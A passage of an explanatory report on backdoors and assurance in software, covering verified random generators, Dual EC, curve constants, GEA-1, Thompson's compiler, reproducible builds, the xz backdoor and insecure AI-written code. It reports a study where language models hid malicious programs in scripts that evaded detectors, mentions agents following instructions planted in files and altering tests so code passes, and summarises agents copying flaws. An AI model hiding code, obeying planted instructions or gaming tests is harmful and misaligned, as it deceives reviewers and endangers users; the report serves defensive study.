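where ε is the most that D could gain from a weakness in HMAC. Ye and colleagues calculate this for 2^48 requests of ten blocks and an attacker with a million processors running for a year. The result is about 2^−52, or 1 in 4.5 quadrillion, provided that nobody has a better attack on SHA-256 than the general methods that work on any hash function.

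The proof does not cover every part of the generator equally:

| Part | Purpose | Does the code follow the standard? | Is this part secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantiate | Turns entropy into the first k and v | Proved | Assumed |
| Generate | Produces output | Proved | Proved |
| Update | Changes k and v after each request | Proved | Proved |
| Reseed | Mixes in fresh entropy | Proved | Not proved |

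Instantiate is hard to analyze because it gives the entropy to HMAC as the message and uses a fixed string of zeros as the key. Existing proofs that HMAC can turn uneven entropy into uniform bits require a random key, so they may not apply. The team instead assumed that k and v start out perfectly random. Nobody has shown that Instantiate is weak, but the faults in Debian's OpenSSL and in the routers of 2012 both arose at this seeding stage.

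The security proof also assumes that D fixes its requests in advance, and it omits the optional inputs that a program can supply for extra protection. Neither proof covers side channels, which leak information through things like the time a calculation takes.

The verified program also differs slightly from the one in mbedTLS. The team's tools could not handle a C keyword that stops the compiler from deleting a step that clears an array, so the team removed the keyword. They also replaced mbedTLS's HMAC code with OpenSSL's, because some team members had already verified it.

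They compiled the result with CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof. Anyone who uses an ordinary compiler has to trust it. Even with CompCert, users must trust Coq's proof checker, the description of the processor and the statement of the theorem. That statement and its definitions take up roughly 400 lines, compared with nearly 15,000 lines of proof that only Coq has to check. The work took about seven person-months, five of them for the security proof.

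Ye and colleagues conclude that the generator has no bugs and "no backdoors, purposeful or otherwise". This claim is too broad, because they had not proved that Instantiate or Reseed is secure. It is well supported for Generate and Update. A trapdoor in those functions would let some feasible adversary D beat the bound, so it could exist only if SHA-256 had a weakness that the proof assumes it does not have.

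### Would a proof have caught Debian's error?

Ye and colleagues think a proof attempt would probably have caught Debian's error. The edited code ignored the contents of the seed, so nobody could have proved that it met a specification requiring their use. The proof tool would also have rejected OpenSSL's original code, because that code read memory the program had not yet written to. OpenSSL's developers would themselves have had to remove that read, which caused the warning.

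This assumes that people run the proof again after every change. Ye and colleagues suggest that programmers would be less likely to casually change code that came with a proof. That seems plausible, but it is a guess. They also mention Entroscope, a 2016 tool that checks specifically for entropy lost during seeding. It found a bug in another library, Libgcrypt, and they say it would have detected Debian's bug.

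A proof would not have helped if correct code had requested random bits from a device and received predictable ones, much as the routers' software did from Linux.

### HACL* and the unverified code around it

Firefox and Linux both contain code from HACL*, a verified library. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote the library in F* and proved that its encryption, hashing and signature code matches mathematical specifications. A compiler then translates the F* into C.

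*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's record over nine years. The project produces 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of F*. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect this code to particular computer systems. Most of the bugs that users reported were in those lines, such as mishandled byte order on machines the developers had not tested. Twice, the team found a mistake in a specification and had to change both the code and its proof.

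Bhargavan, who worked on HACL*, also co-founded Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. Libcrux is written in Rust, and its developers have verified only part of it. In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen flaws, nine of them in code that no proof covered.

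One of the nine, a mistake in byte order, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, a library that numbers messages with a 32-bit counter and uses the number to encrypt them. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would have returned to zero without warning, and the library would have reused numbers that must never repeat. An ordinary functional test would be very unlikely to run long enough to reveal this, but someone trying to prove that the numbers never repeat would have found it straight away.

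Bhargavan replied that bugs in unverified code are to be expected and that nobody had found any in the verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers.

The easiest error to follow involves rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits. To expand them later, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. When d is 4, the divisor is 16, so the program should add 8. The specification always added 1,664, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. It therefore expanded 0 to 1,664/16 = 104 instead of 0.

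The Rust code did this calculation correctly, so no valid proof could have shown that it matched the incorrect specification, and attempting one would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have tied the code to a wrong definition, but nobody could have finished them. The mistake survived because the build settings made F* accept that part of the proof without checking it. Running the specification on known-answer tests, as Ye and colleagues did with theirs, would very probably have exposed the mistake too.

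In another case, a proof relied on the statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. F* would have rejected the proof, but the default settings skipped slow proofs, including this one. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified, although a comment in the file gave it a lower status.

Bhargavan's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The three errors did not make the program misbehave, but users had been told of proofs that no computer had checked. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented their proofs and whether they ran them automatically. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) adds that hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*, can change the code's meaning.

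Verification has also exposed flaws in other people's code. While verifying their version of ML-KEM, the libcrux developers found that the time taken by a division in several existing implementations depended on secret data, a flaw known as KyberSlash. According to the OpenSSL Conference slides for *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, the libcrux checks prevent such leaks in the Rust source but not those the compiler introduces.

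### Why Dual EC would pass

A perfect implementation of Dual EC could be proved correct and would still contain the trapdoor, because the standard itself specifies the points P and Q and the steps of the calculation. Juniper's altered Q could also have passed verification if the intruder had changed the specification to match, just as somebody changed the expected answer in the device's self-test.

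Ye and colleagues report that their co-author Adam Petcher showed in his 2015 doctoral thesis that formalising the security of Dual EC leads to a theorem that can't be proved.

The difficulty comes from the link between the two points. A proof must show that the output, which comes from sQ, gives D no useful information about the next state, which comes from sP. This is false if D contains the number d for which P = dQ. For any fixed pair of points such a D exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. The proof therefore has to assume that someone chose the points at random and did not keep d. (It would also have to deal with the bias in Dual EC's output.)

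That assumption would have been part of the theorem, where every reader could see it and ask whether it was true. Kelsey asked where Q came from in 2004, but the answer stayed in private e-mails for ten years.

Ye and colleagues want NIST to require machine-checked security proofs for its standards, and say this would probably have detected flaws like those in Juniper's devices. Such a requirement would have made Dual EC much harder to standardise. It would not have revealed that ScreenOS never ran its second generator, because that error was in Juniper's code. Finding that error would have required a correctness proof for the whole chain of generators in ScreenOS.

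### Constants with a published derivation

HMAC-DRBG has no unexplained constants of its own. It starts from bytes with the values 0 and 1, and SHA-256 uses digits from the roots of small prime numbers. Cryptographers call such values "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because the designer seems to have had no chance to choose them for a hidden purpose. Other designs use digits of π or e, or the sines of whole numbers.

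Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, tested how much protection this gives. They imagined a standards author who knows of a secret weakness in a small fraction of elliptic curves. If the public would accept any of N curves, the author can expect to find a weak one among them as long as at least one in every N elliptic curves has the weakness.

Some standards generate a curve by hashing a seed, so the author can't pick the curve directly. But an author who doesn't have to explain the seed can keep trying new ones. The NIST curves have unexplained seeds, and in 1999 the cryptographer M. Scott asked of their designers, "Do they want to be distrusted?" To demonstrate the problem, Bernstein and colleagues searched for a curve with a constant that begins with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which occurs about once in 4.3 billion. They found one in seven hours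 on 41 graphics processors.

A German group called Brainpool tried to remove this freedom by deriving its seeds from π and e. Bernstein and colleagues found that many choices remained, including which natural constant to start from, which hash function to apply and what to do when a curve proves unsuitable. By combining reasonable-looking choices, they could produce millions of curves. They derived one of these from cos(1) with a simpler procedure than Brainpool's, and it had a constant containing the digits BADA55.

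Bernstein and colleagues also found that most of Brainpool's own curves did not come from its published procedure. When they ran the procedure, they got different results for every standard curve shorter than 512 bits. A document published a few years after the standard describes a slightly different procedure that does produce the standard curves. The researchers found no earlier mention of the discrepancy, which suggests that hardly anyone had checked the derivation by running it.

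BADA55 is only a harmless text pattern, and the paper gives no evidence that a secret class of weak curves exists. Its argument also applies less well to Dual EC, where a saboteur needs to know the secret number d. If the standard had derived Q from the hash of a published text, a saboteur could have chosen freely among a million texts and still not learned d. A published derivation can therefore prevent this kind of trapdoor, although it protects only weakly against an author who searches for a rare flaw.

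### Micali–Schnorr: unexplained numbers without a known attack

The international standard that contained Dual EC also included a generator based on work by Silvio Micali and Claus Schnorr. The generator uses a modulus N, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e. At each step it raises its state to the power e and takes the remainder after division by N. The leading bits of that remainder become the next state and the rest become output.

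The standard recommended values of N without documenting where they came from. In 2023 Davis, Green and colleagues examined whether these values could hide a backdoor, in *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*. Released correspondence indicates that the NSA wrote this part of the standard and generated the values. With Dual EC, the author could have chosen the points without learning d, but here, according to the standard, its author chose the prime factors of N, so somebody must have had them at some point.

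It is unclear how knowing the primes would help an eavesdropper. The primes make it easy to undo the exponentiation, but only with the whole result, and an eavesdropper doesn't see the leading bits. Davis and colleagues proved that a design of this shape can remain secure even if the operation inside it is easy to reverse, so a backdoor would have to exploit the particular algebra of exponentiation. They built backdoors into two related generators, but could neither find a general one for Micali–Schnorr nor rule it out.

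They did find a more ordinary fault. The standard allowed users to pick certain exponents that would let an attacker work out the generator's state from a single block of output. Code using one of those exponents would have met the specification, and a correctness proof would have confirmed that.

Davis and colleagues knew of no product that used the generator. The third edition of the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Security techniques — Random bit generation* (2025) lists the removal of the generator and of Dual EC among its main changes.

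### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40-bit security

The cipher GEA-1 protected mobile internet traffic on early phone networks. The European standards body ETSI had it designed in 1998 and kept the specification secret. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, by Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), is the first full public analysis and relies on a copy of the specification from an anonymous source.

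GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third registers together hold 64 bits, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2^40 joint starting states, rather than the expected number of close to 2^64. Breaking GEA-1 therefore takes about as much work as trying every 40-bit key, which is nearly 17 million times less than trying every 64-bit key.

Known-answer tests could not reveal this, because the specification itself defined the weak cipher. A short calculation gives the number of possible states, but doing it requires having the specification and thinking to consider those two registers together, even though each looks fine on its own.

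To test whether this was an accident, Beierle and colleagues replaced the wiring of the two registers with random alternatives. None of their million attempts came close to such a large loss. Historical documents also point to a deliberate limit. ETSI specified that the cipher should be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, and French rules from 1998 relaxed controls on the use and import of ciphers that could be broken in 2^40 attempts. ETSI's evaluators had judged the security "adequate". Together, the comparison with random designs and the documents are strong evidence of intent.

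ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, two years after other researchers partly reconstructed it and demonstrated an attack. Its successor, GEA-2, does not have the same flaw, but Beierle and colleagues found a different, less practical way to break it.

### Proofs for AI-written code

The main obstacle to formal proofs has long been the labor they take. Seven person-months is a lot to spend on one component, and most software teams have nobody who can do the work. AI is changing that. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, over a thousand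 times the length of the HMAC-DRBG proof. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Lean could check all those lines, so nobody needed to read them. People did need to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians had long agreed on how to state it. Software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do.

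A coding agent that implements HMAC-DRBG can work from NIST's standard, and others can compare the agent's specification with the published text. If a company asks the agent for a new program, the agent may have to write the specification too. A misunderstanding can then appear in both the specification and the code, and the proof will still succeed. Someone who didn't write the code should read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

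A proof can miss a weakness if the specification leaves out a requirement. Coldcard's firmware included working code for its hardware random number generator, and a proof about that code alone would have succeeded even though new wallets took their numbers from elsewhere. A useful specification would have required every new wallet's secret to come from the hardware generator.

The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Coq and Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a finished theorem, which makes skipped steps like those in libcrux easier to find. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and AI systems that analyse cryptographic designs may be able to help. If an agent puts an unexplained constant in the code, it is safest to replace it with one whose derivation other people can reproduce, or to choose a design that doesn't need one.

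## 1984–2026: Tracing where code came from, from Thompson's compiler to xz

The proofs described above mostly concern source code, the text that programmers write. A computer runs the executable that a compiler produces from that source. If somebody tampers with the compiler, or changes the source before it is compiled, people can read and verify one program while their computers run another. Provenance is the record of who or what produced the software, from which sources and by which steps. Checking it can expose such a substitution even if the program passes all its tests.

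### Thompson's compiler

Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so each version compiles the next. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how this means a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source code.

Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. To add \v to the compiler, a programmer has to write 11 in the compiler's source once and compile it. After that, the source can define \v as \v, because the existing executable supplies the number. Every later version will also contain the number, although it no longer appears in the source.

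Sabotage can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler itself and put both alterations back whenever someone recompiled it. He could then delete both from the source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

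Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the idea in 1974, in a security evaluation of an earlier operating system, Multics, for the US Air Force. Thompson also tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed, but it did not leave the company.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can follow that advice, since it would also rule out other people's compilers, operating systems and processors.

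### Checking one compiler with another

David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, developed a practical test for this kind of sabotage. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls the suspect compiler A and uses an unrelated compiler, T, to check it:

1. Compile A's published source with T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates differently. But if the published source is really A's source, B should do the same job as A.
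2. Compile the same source again, this time with B, to get a third executable, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B should translate any program identically, including A's own source. If A has not been tampered with, it produces another copy of itself when it compiles its own source, and Wheeler recommends confirming this first. C should therefore match A exactly. If A contains hidden instructions, they will be missing from C, because A was not used to make C.

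T can be slow, old or even sabotaged in some other way, as long as it contains nothing that would affect this test. To escape detection, a saboteur would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways, which is especially unlikely if T is much older than A. The test also requires a deterministic compiler, since otherwise even an untampered A might not match C.

Wheeler first used diverse double-compiling on a small C compiler, with the widely used GCC as the trusted compiler (T). His 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately sabotaged one.

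A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source. Wheeler points out that the source may still contain errors or sabotage. But reviewers can look for them in the source, where Thompson's alterations would not have appeared.

Another approach is to avoid relying on an existing compiler. Developers start with a tiny program, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. The developers of Guix, a system for building and installing software, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, according to *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025). A person can check that many bytes by hand, but must still trust the processor that runs them.

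### Reproducible builds and signed records

Wheeler's test covers the compiler, but somebody can also tamper with the computer that compiles other programs. Software projects guard against this with reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. Several independent parties can then rebuild a program and detect a compromised build machine because its output differs from theirs.

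Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output, and removing these differences has taken years. In May 2026 Debian began to block new packages from its testing version if others can't reproduce them. It also began to block updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team* that there would be exceptions. By then more than 98% of the builds in the testing version were reproducible, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The monthly report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a tool that lets a Debian system install only packages that others have reproduced.

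A signed build record covers the steps before and after compilation. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. The in-toto framework uses signatures to record who is responsible for each step and can check that there are no gaps between steps. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, recommend also publishing an entry for every release in a public log. Each entry would contain a hash of the released file and identify the exact version of the source. Anyone could rebuild the program from that source and compare hashes. If someone used a developer's stolen key to publish a false release, the developer could see the unexpected entry.

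### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending in improvements. Other accounts later pressured Collin, complaining that the project was moving too slowly. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could apparently approve changes alone.

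That position also brought trust from outside the project. When Jia Tan asked to change how Google's automated testing service handled xz, Google's system identified Jia Tan as a maintainer and marked the request as ready to accept. The change helped hide the later attack.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on some Linux servers through SSH, without logging in. For everybody else, SSH still accepted and refused logins correctly.

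Most of the hidden code was in xz's public repository, where developers keep the source and a history of every change. It looked like data for testing the compression programs. The instructions that built it into the finished software were only in the release package, a separate bundle of source code that Jia Tan prepared and signed. Linux distributions commonly build software from such packages.

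Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the Postgres database, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. He published his discovery on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). In one comparison, an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The server correctly refused both attempts, so a functional test would have passed. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warning had prompted Debian's faulty edit in 2006.

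The compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Finding them at that stage was lucky, because few people would have investigated a half-second delay.

### What would have flagged xz

Checking the signature would not have helped, because Jia Tan had signed the package. "Signed sources don't help" when the signer is the problem, Adams (2024) wrote on a mailing list for Fedora, another Linux distribution. A reproducible build would not have helped on its own either, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the release package would have obtained the same compromised program, and the match would have falsely reassured them.

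Comparing the release package with the repository would have shown a difference, but such differences are normal because developers add ready-made installation scripts and manuals to the package to save other people work. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Kekalainen audited a later, legitimate version of xz. Its package contained a generated script of more than 26,000 lines that was not in the repository. Kekalainen concluded that even a careful packager could not reasonably have been expected to spot the malicious change.

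A better check is to recreate the whole package from the repository automatically, which exposes any line that the repository and the published steps don't explain. Postgres already makes its packages reproducible in this way, but the method only works if each project cooperates. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes an attempt to recreate the release package, usually called a "tarball", for xz 5.8.1, which was released after the attack. The attempt required imitating the maintainer's computer, including an oddly labelled version of one tool that appeared to come from another Linux distribution.

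Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, proposed a check that does not need the maintainer's help. It compiles the program twice, once from the release package and once from the repository, and compares the executables. The extra manuals and scripts in the release package should not change the executable. Malka found that the two executables were identical for a version of xz without the backdoor.

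They were also identical for the compromised version at first, because the backdoor activated only on certain kinds of Linux system, and NixOS was not one of them. When Malka imitated the conditions that triggered it, one file grew from 210 to 258 kilobytes and the files no longer matched. The check would therefore have worked on the systems the attacker targeted, if their builds of xz were reproducible. Malka's tests on NixOS suggest that this was achievable, since xz was reproducible in all 17 snapshots from 2017 to 2023.

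Distributions could also ignore release packages and build directly from repositories. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on and found only 10 that used an archive generated automatically from the repository. They could not determine the source of nine others.

In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion among Debian developers, Vincent Bernat objected that if tarballs had been checked against the repository, the attacker would have put the missing part there as well. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so they would have had more chances to notice. Bernat is right that the check wouldn't have stopped a determined attacker, but it would still have been an improvement, because it would have forced the attacker to put all of the backdoor where the project's other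 developers worked.

A signed record linking the package to a version in the repository would have made the gap easier to see, if distributions had rejected packages without one. Python's developers discussed such records in *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?*. Python's package index already had a system that could tie a release to an exact version of its source, but one participant thought enforcement was still very far off.

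### The same checks on earlier cases

A provenance record for Dual EC would have had an obvious blank for the origin of the points P and Q, which Kelsey asked about in 2004. The NSA's later answer, that the origin was classified, would have filled the blank with a claim nobody could check. The record would have pointed to the right question, but it could not have shown whether the NSA kept the secret number.

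It might have done more at Juniper, where somebody replaced one of those points in 2012. If the intruder made the change outside the company's normal process, a rebuild from approved source would not have matched the firmware that customers received. If the intruder used an engineer's account, a signed history would at least have shown which account changed a security constant and when, so a reviewer could have asked the engineer about it. Neither check would have caught the 2008 changes that made the later attack possible, since Juniper's own engineers appear to have made them.

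Debian's error in 2006 would have passed every check in this section. A known maintainer made the edit openly and explained why, and the faulty executable matched its source. Debian's 2026 rule would have allowed the package as long as others could reproduce it.

### Checking contributors instead of contents

Xz is also a warning about how little reviewers can learn from a project's files. In *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models*, Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could recognise documents and scripts in which an AI model had hidden a malicious program. They showed sets of three files to 28 people who had, or were studying for, a computing-related degree. Two files in each set came from real projects, and participants had to pick the one that did not belong.

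Participants chose correctly in 40% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Each person judged four sets, so the group gave about 45 correct answers out of 112, about eight more than guessing would produce, and a difference that small could be luck. Participants did better on one type of document, with up to 67% correct, but in a real project they would not know that one file in three was suspect.

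The study did not reproduce a full code review. The participants saw files in isolation, whereas a project's own developers might notice that nobody had needed a new script. The participants also knew that one file in each set had something wrong with it, which gave them a large advantage over an ordinary reviewer.

Software did not detect the altered scripts well enough either. The best detector of AI-written text caught 31% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine scripts. If one script in 10,000 contained a hidden program, this tool would raise more than 300 false alarms for every real detection.

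The researchers also trained a detector on examples from their own method. With the same rate of false alarms, it recognised 94.8% of the altered files when they were mixed with human-written files, but none when they were mixed with ordinary AI-written files. It had apparently learned to recognise AI writing, which makes it less useful as more honest contributors use AI. Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues suggest banning AI-written contributions as a possible first step, but acknowledge that a ban would be difficult to enforce.

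They mainly recommend focusing more on "who contributes to software rather than on what is contributed". They say projects should verify the identities of people who change critical components, watch for unusual behaviour, and require signed changes so that investigators can trace them. Thompson similarly suggested in 1984 that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than trusting a statement that it was clean.

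This would make attacks harder, but contributors are difficult to judge. In the xz case, Jia Tan spent more than two years doing apparently useful work. An identity check might have deterred someone using a pseudonym, though Lins and colleagues note that attackers can steal an identity or bribe its owner. They also warn that publishing developers' real names could expose some, such as those working on privacy tools, to persecution. The evidence that reviewers miss hidden programs is a good reason to check contributors as well, but not to relax the review of what they submit.

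### Records for AI-written code

With a coding agent, it is less clear who the contributor is. A change may appear under an employee's name although a model wrote it, and the model may have followed instructions from a file or web page that the employee never saw. A useful record would therefore include more than a name:

| Item to record | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Find other code from the same model if it turns out to make a particular mistake |
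| Prompt, and the files and web pages the agent read | See whether somebody asked for the weakness or the agent copied it from elsewhere |
| Commands the agent ran and the tests it changed | Notice if the agent altered a test so that its code would pass |
| Human reviewer and what they examined | Distinguish code that someone read closely from code that someone only approved |

Most projects record much less than this. Git, the system behind most public repositories, stores an author, a date and a message for each change, but has no separate field for an AI model. Some coding agents add a line to the message naming themselves as co-author. The Linux kernel's documentation asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool and model version. Contributors can leave these lines out, and reviewers have no reliable way to tell. Signed build records don't supply the missing information,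 since they usually start with existing source code and connect it to a release.

Even a complete record may not let anyone repeat the work. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely candidates, and one different choice near the start can lead to a different program. Even with random choice turned off, small rounding differences between runs can change which candidate ranks first. Companies also update and withdraw their models. The code an agent writes depends on the files, web pages and test results it encountered, and these may have changed too.

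Wheeler's test assumes a deterministic compiler, and a coding agent is not deterministic, so a prompt cannot replace source code as the starting point of a reproducible build. Developers can still start from the agent's finished source code, sign it, and make every later step reproducible. This protects the code from tampering after the agent has written it, but someone still has to examine what the agent wrote.

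Agents can reduce the amount of material in a project that nobody can reproduce. Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves, which would have removed the place where most of the xz backdoor was hidden. An agent that needs test data or a table of constants can likewise write a short deterministic program to generate them, which reviewers can read and rerun.

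A trustworthy origin would still not make the code safe. A record can show that a well-known model wrote a program for an honest employee and that nobody altered it afterwards, yet the program may seed its random number generator with the time of day. A model that consistently makes this mistake would repeat it in a rerun, so an exact match would not rule the mistake out. A model's name and version also do not show whether someone tampered with its training.

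A record of where code came from is more useful once somebody has found a flaw by another method. Coinspect had no record of which wallet apps had used the faulty CryptoJS code, so it may have missed some. If a model turns out to make the same mistake in many programs, owners who recorded which model wrote their code will know which programs to check.

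## 2021–2026: Unintended weaknesses in AI-written code

Knowing which model wrote a program helps most if the model makes the same mistake for many users. Researchers have looked for security mistakes in AI-written code since 2021 and have found many. Most are mistakes that ordinary functional tests miss but a careful reader can see.

### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured AI's share of all new code. Several companies, most of which sell AI or code-checking tools, have published figures for part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* gives Anthropic's figure for its own software. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure and a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's figure. A pull request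 is a proposed change that a project's developers can accept or reject.

Two other groups, AI World and Amplifying, counted co-author lines and other marks that agents leave on public code. AI World did so in *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), and Amplifying (2026) publishes an index of coding agents.

| Who published the figure | What it covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
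| Anthropic (vendor figure) | Code added to its own production software, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Google (vendor figure) | Its own new code, April 2026 | 75% |
| Sonar (vendor survey) | Estimates by 1,149 technology professionals of code that AI wrote or significantly helped with in 2025 | 42% on average |
| GitHub (vendor figure) | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft, September 2026 | Over 40% |
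| Amplifying | 1,990 recent public pull requests with a visible mark of an agent, December 2026 | 17.8% |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author in a million important open-source projects, May 2026 | 10% |

Anthropic and Google build these models, so they probably use them more than a typical company does. The two lowest figures are probably underestimates, because developers can leave out the marks. All the figures are rising fast. GitHub's share was 17% in March 2026, and AI World's was 2% in October 2025.

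Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive but created a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A flaw that only a careful reader would notice is therefore more likely to get through review.

### Repairs that pass their tests

The first studies tested Copilot, a GitHub tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave it tasks that invite security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a security flaw, according to *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026). In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues reported that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was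 secure.

Later studies examine agents, which can edit several files and run tests before they finish. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for agent-written code that passed its functional checks but was still insecure. They used seven agent frameworks, which give a model its tools and organise its work. Some frameworks divide a task among several copies of a model, which act as planner, programmer and reviewer. All seven ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

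The team chose 150 Python tasks from two security collections. In 85 of them, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code. In the other 65, the instructions identified a vulnerability from a real project, and the agent had to repair it. Running seven frameworks on every task made 1,050 runs, of which 20 crashed, timed out or were incomplete, leaving 1,030 results.

Each result first had to be valid Python and pass the available functional checks. The researchers then used static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. One tool, Bandit, looked for known security problems. A second check scored risky combinations, such as text from a user being inserted into a command that the computer executes. Of the results that passed the functional checks, 252 triggered a warning. The researchers read all 252 and confirmed a weakness in 170, so about a third of the warnings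 were false.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task needed, most often by keeping a dangerous function call from the original code. In one example, it added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the command that let an attacker run their own instructions. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. In another 36 cases, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. The remaining 52 contained a new weakness, and in ten of these the agent wrote a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code.

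The AI reviewer rarely caught the problem, but it was a copy of the small model that had written the code, so this result is weak evidence against AI review in general.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but this share doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code, because Bai and colleagues deliberately chose security tasks and picked later ones to find more examples of particular failures. They also read only the results that had triggered a warning, so the count omits any flaw that both automatic checks missed. The study therefore shows that static analysis finds many flaws that tests miss, but it doesn't measure how many flaws static analysis misses.

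### Copying flaws from nearby code

Newer models make the same kind of mistake in a different setting. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents copy security flaws from a project's existing code. The five models tested included the frontier models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In the more realistic of two experiments, the researchers took 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a serious memory error. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere, which they made secure in one version of the project and gave the same kind of flaw in another. The task was otherwise identical.

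One of these tasks needed a bounds check, which makes sure data fits into the memory reserved for it. GPT-5.6 Sol read similar code in another file before writing its own. It included the check when the other file had one and omitted it otherwise.

Each model attempted every task five times in each version, for 100 attempts per version. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer crashed it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91 times with secure code nearby and 42 with insecure code nearby. Across the five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest was 25.

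The second experiment tested three models on 96 tasks in which an agent had to write a new web application. The project already contained other applications, which the agent could read but did not need. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference.

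The effect was much larger in the first experiment partly because the team chose tasks where very similar code already existed, and in some projects they inserted the flaw into that code themselves. The 35-point difference therefore measures what happens when an agent has a close but flawed example to follow, and is weak evidence about everyday programming.

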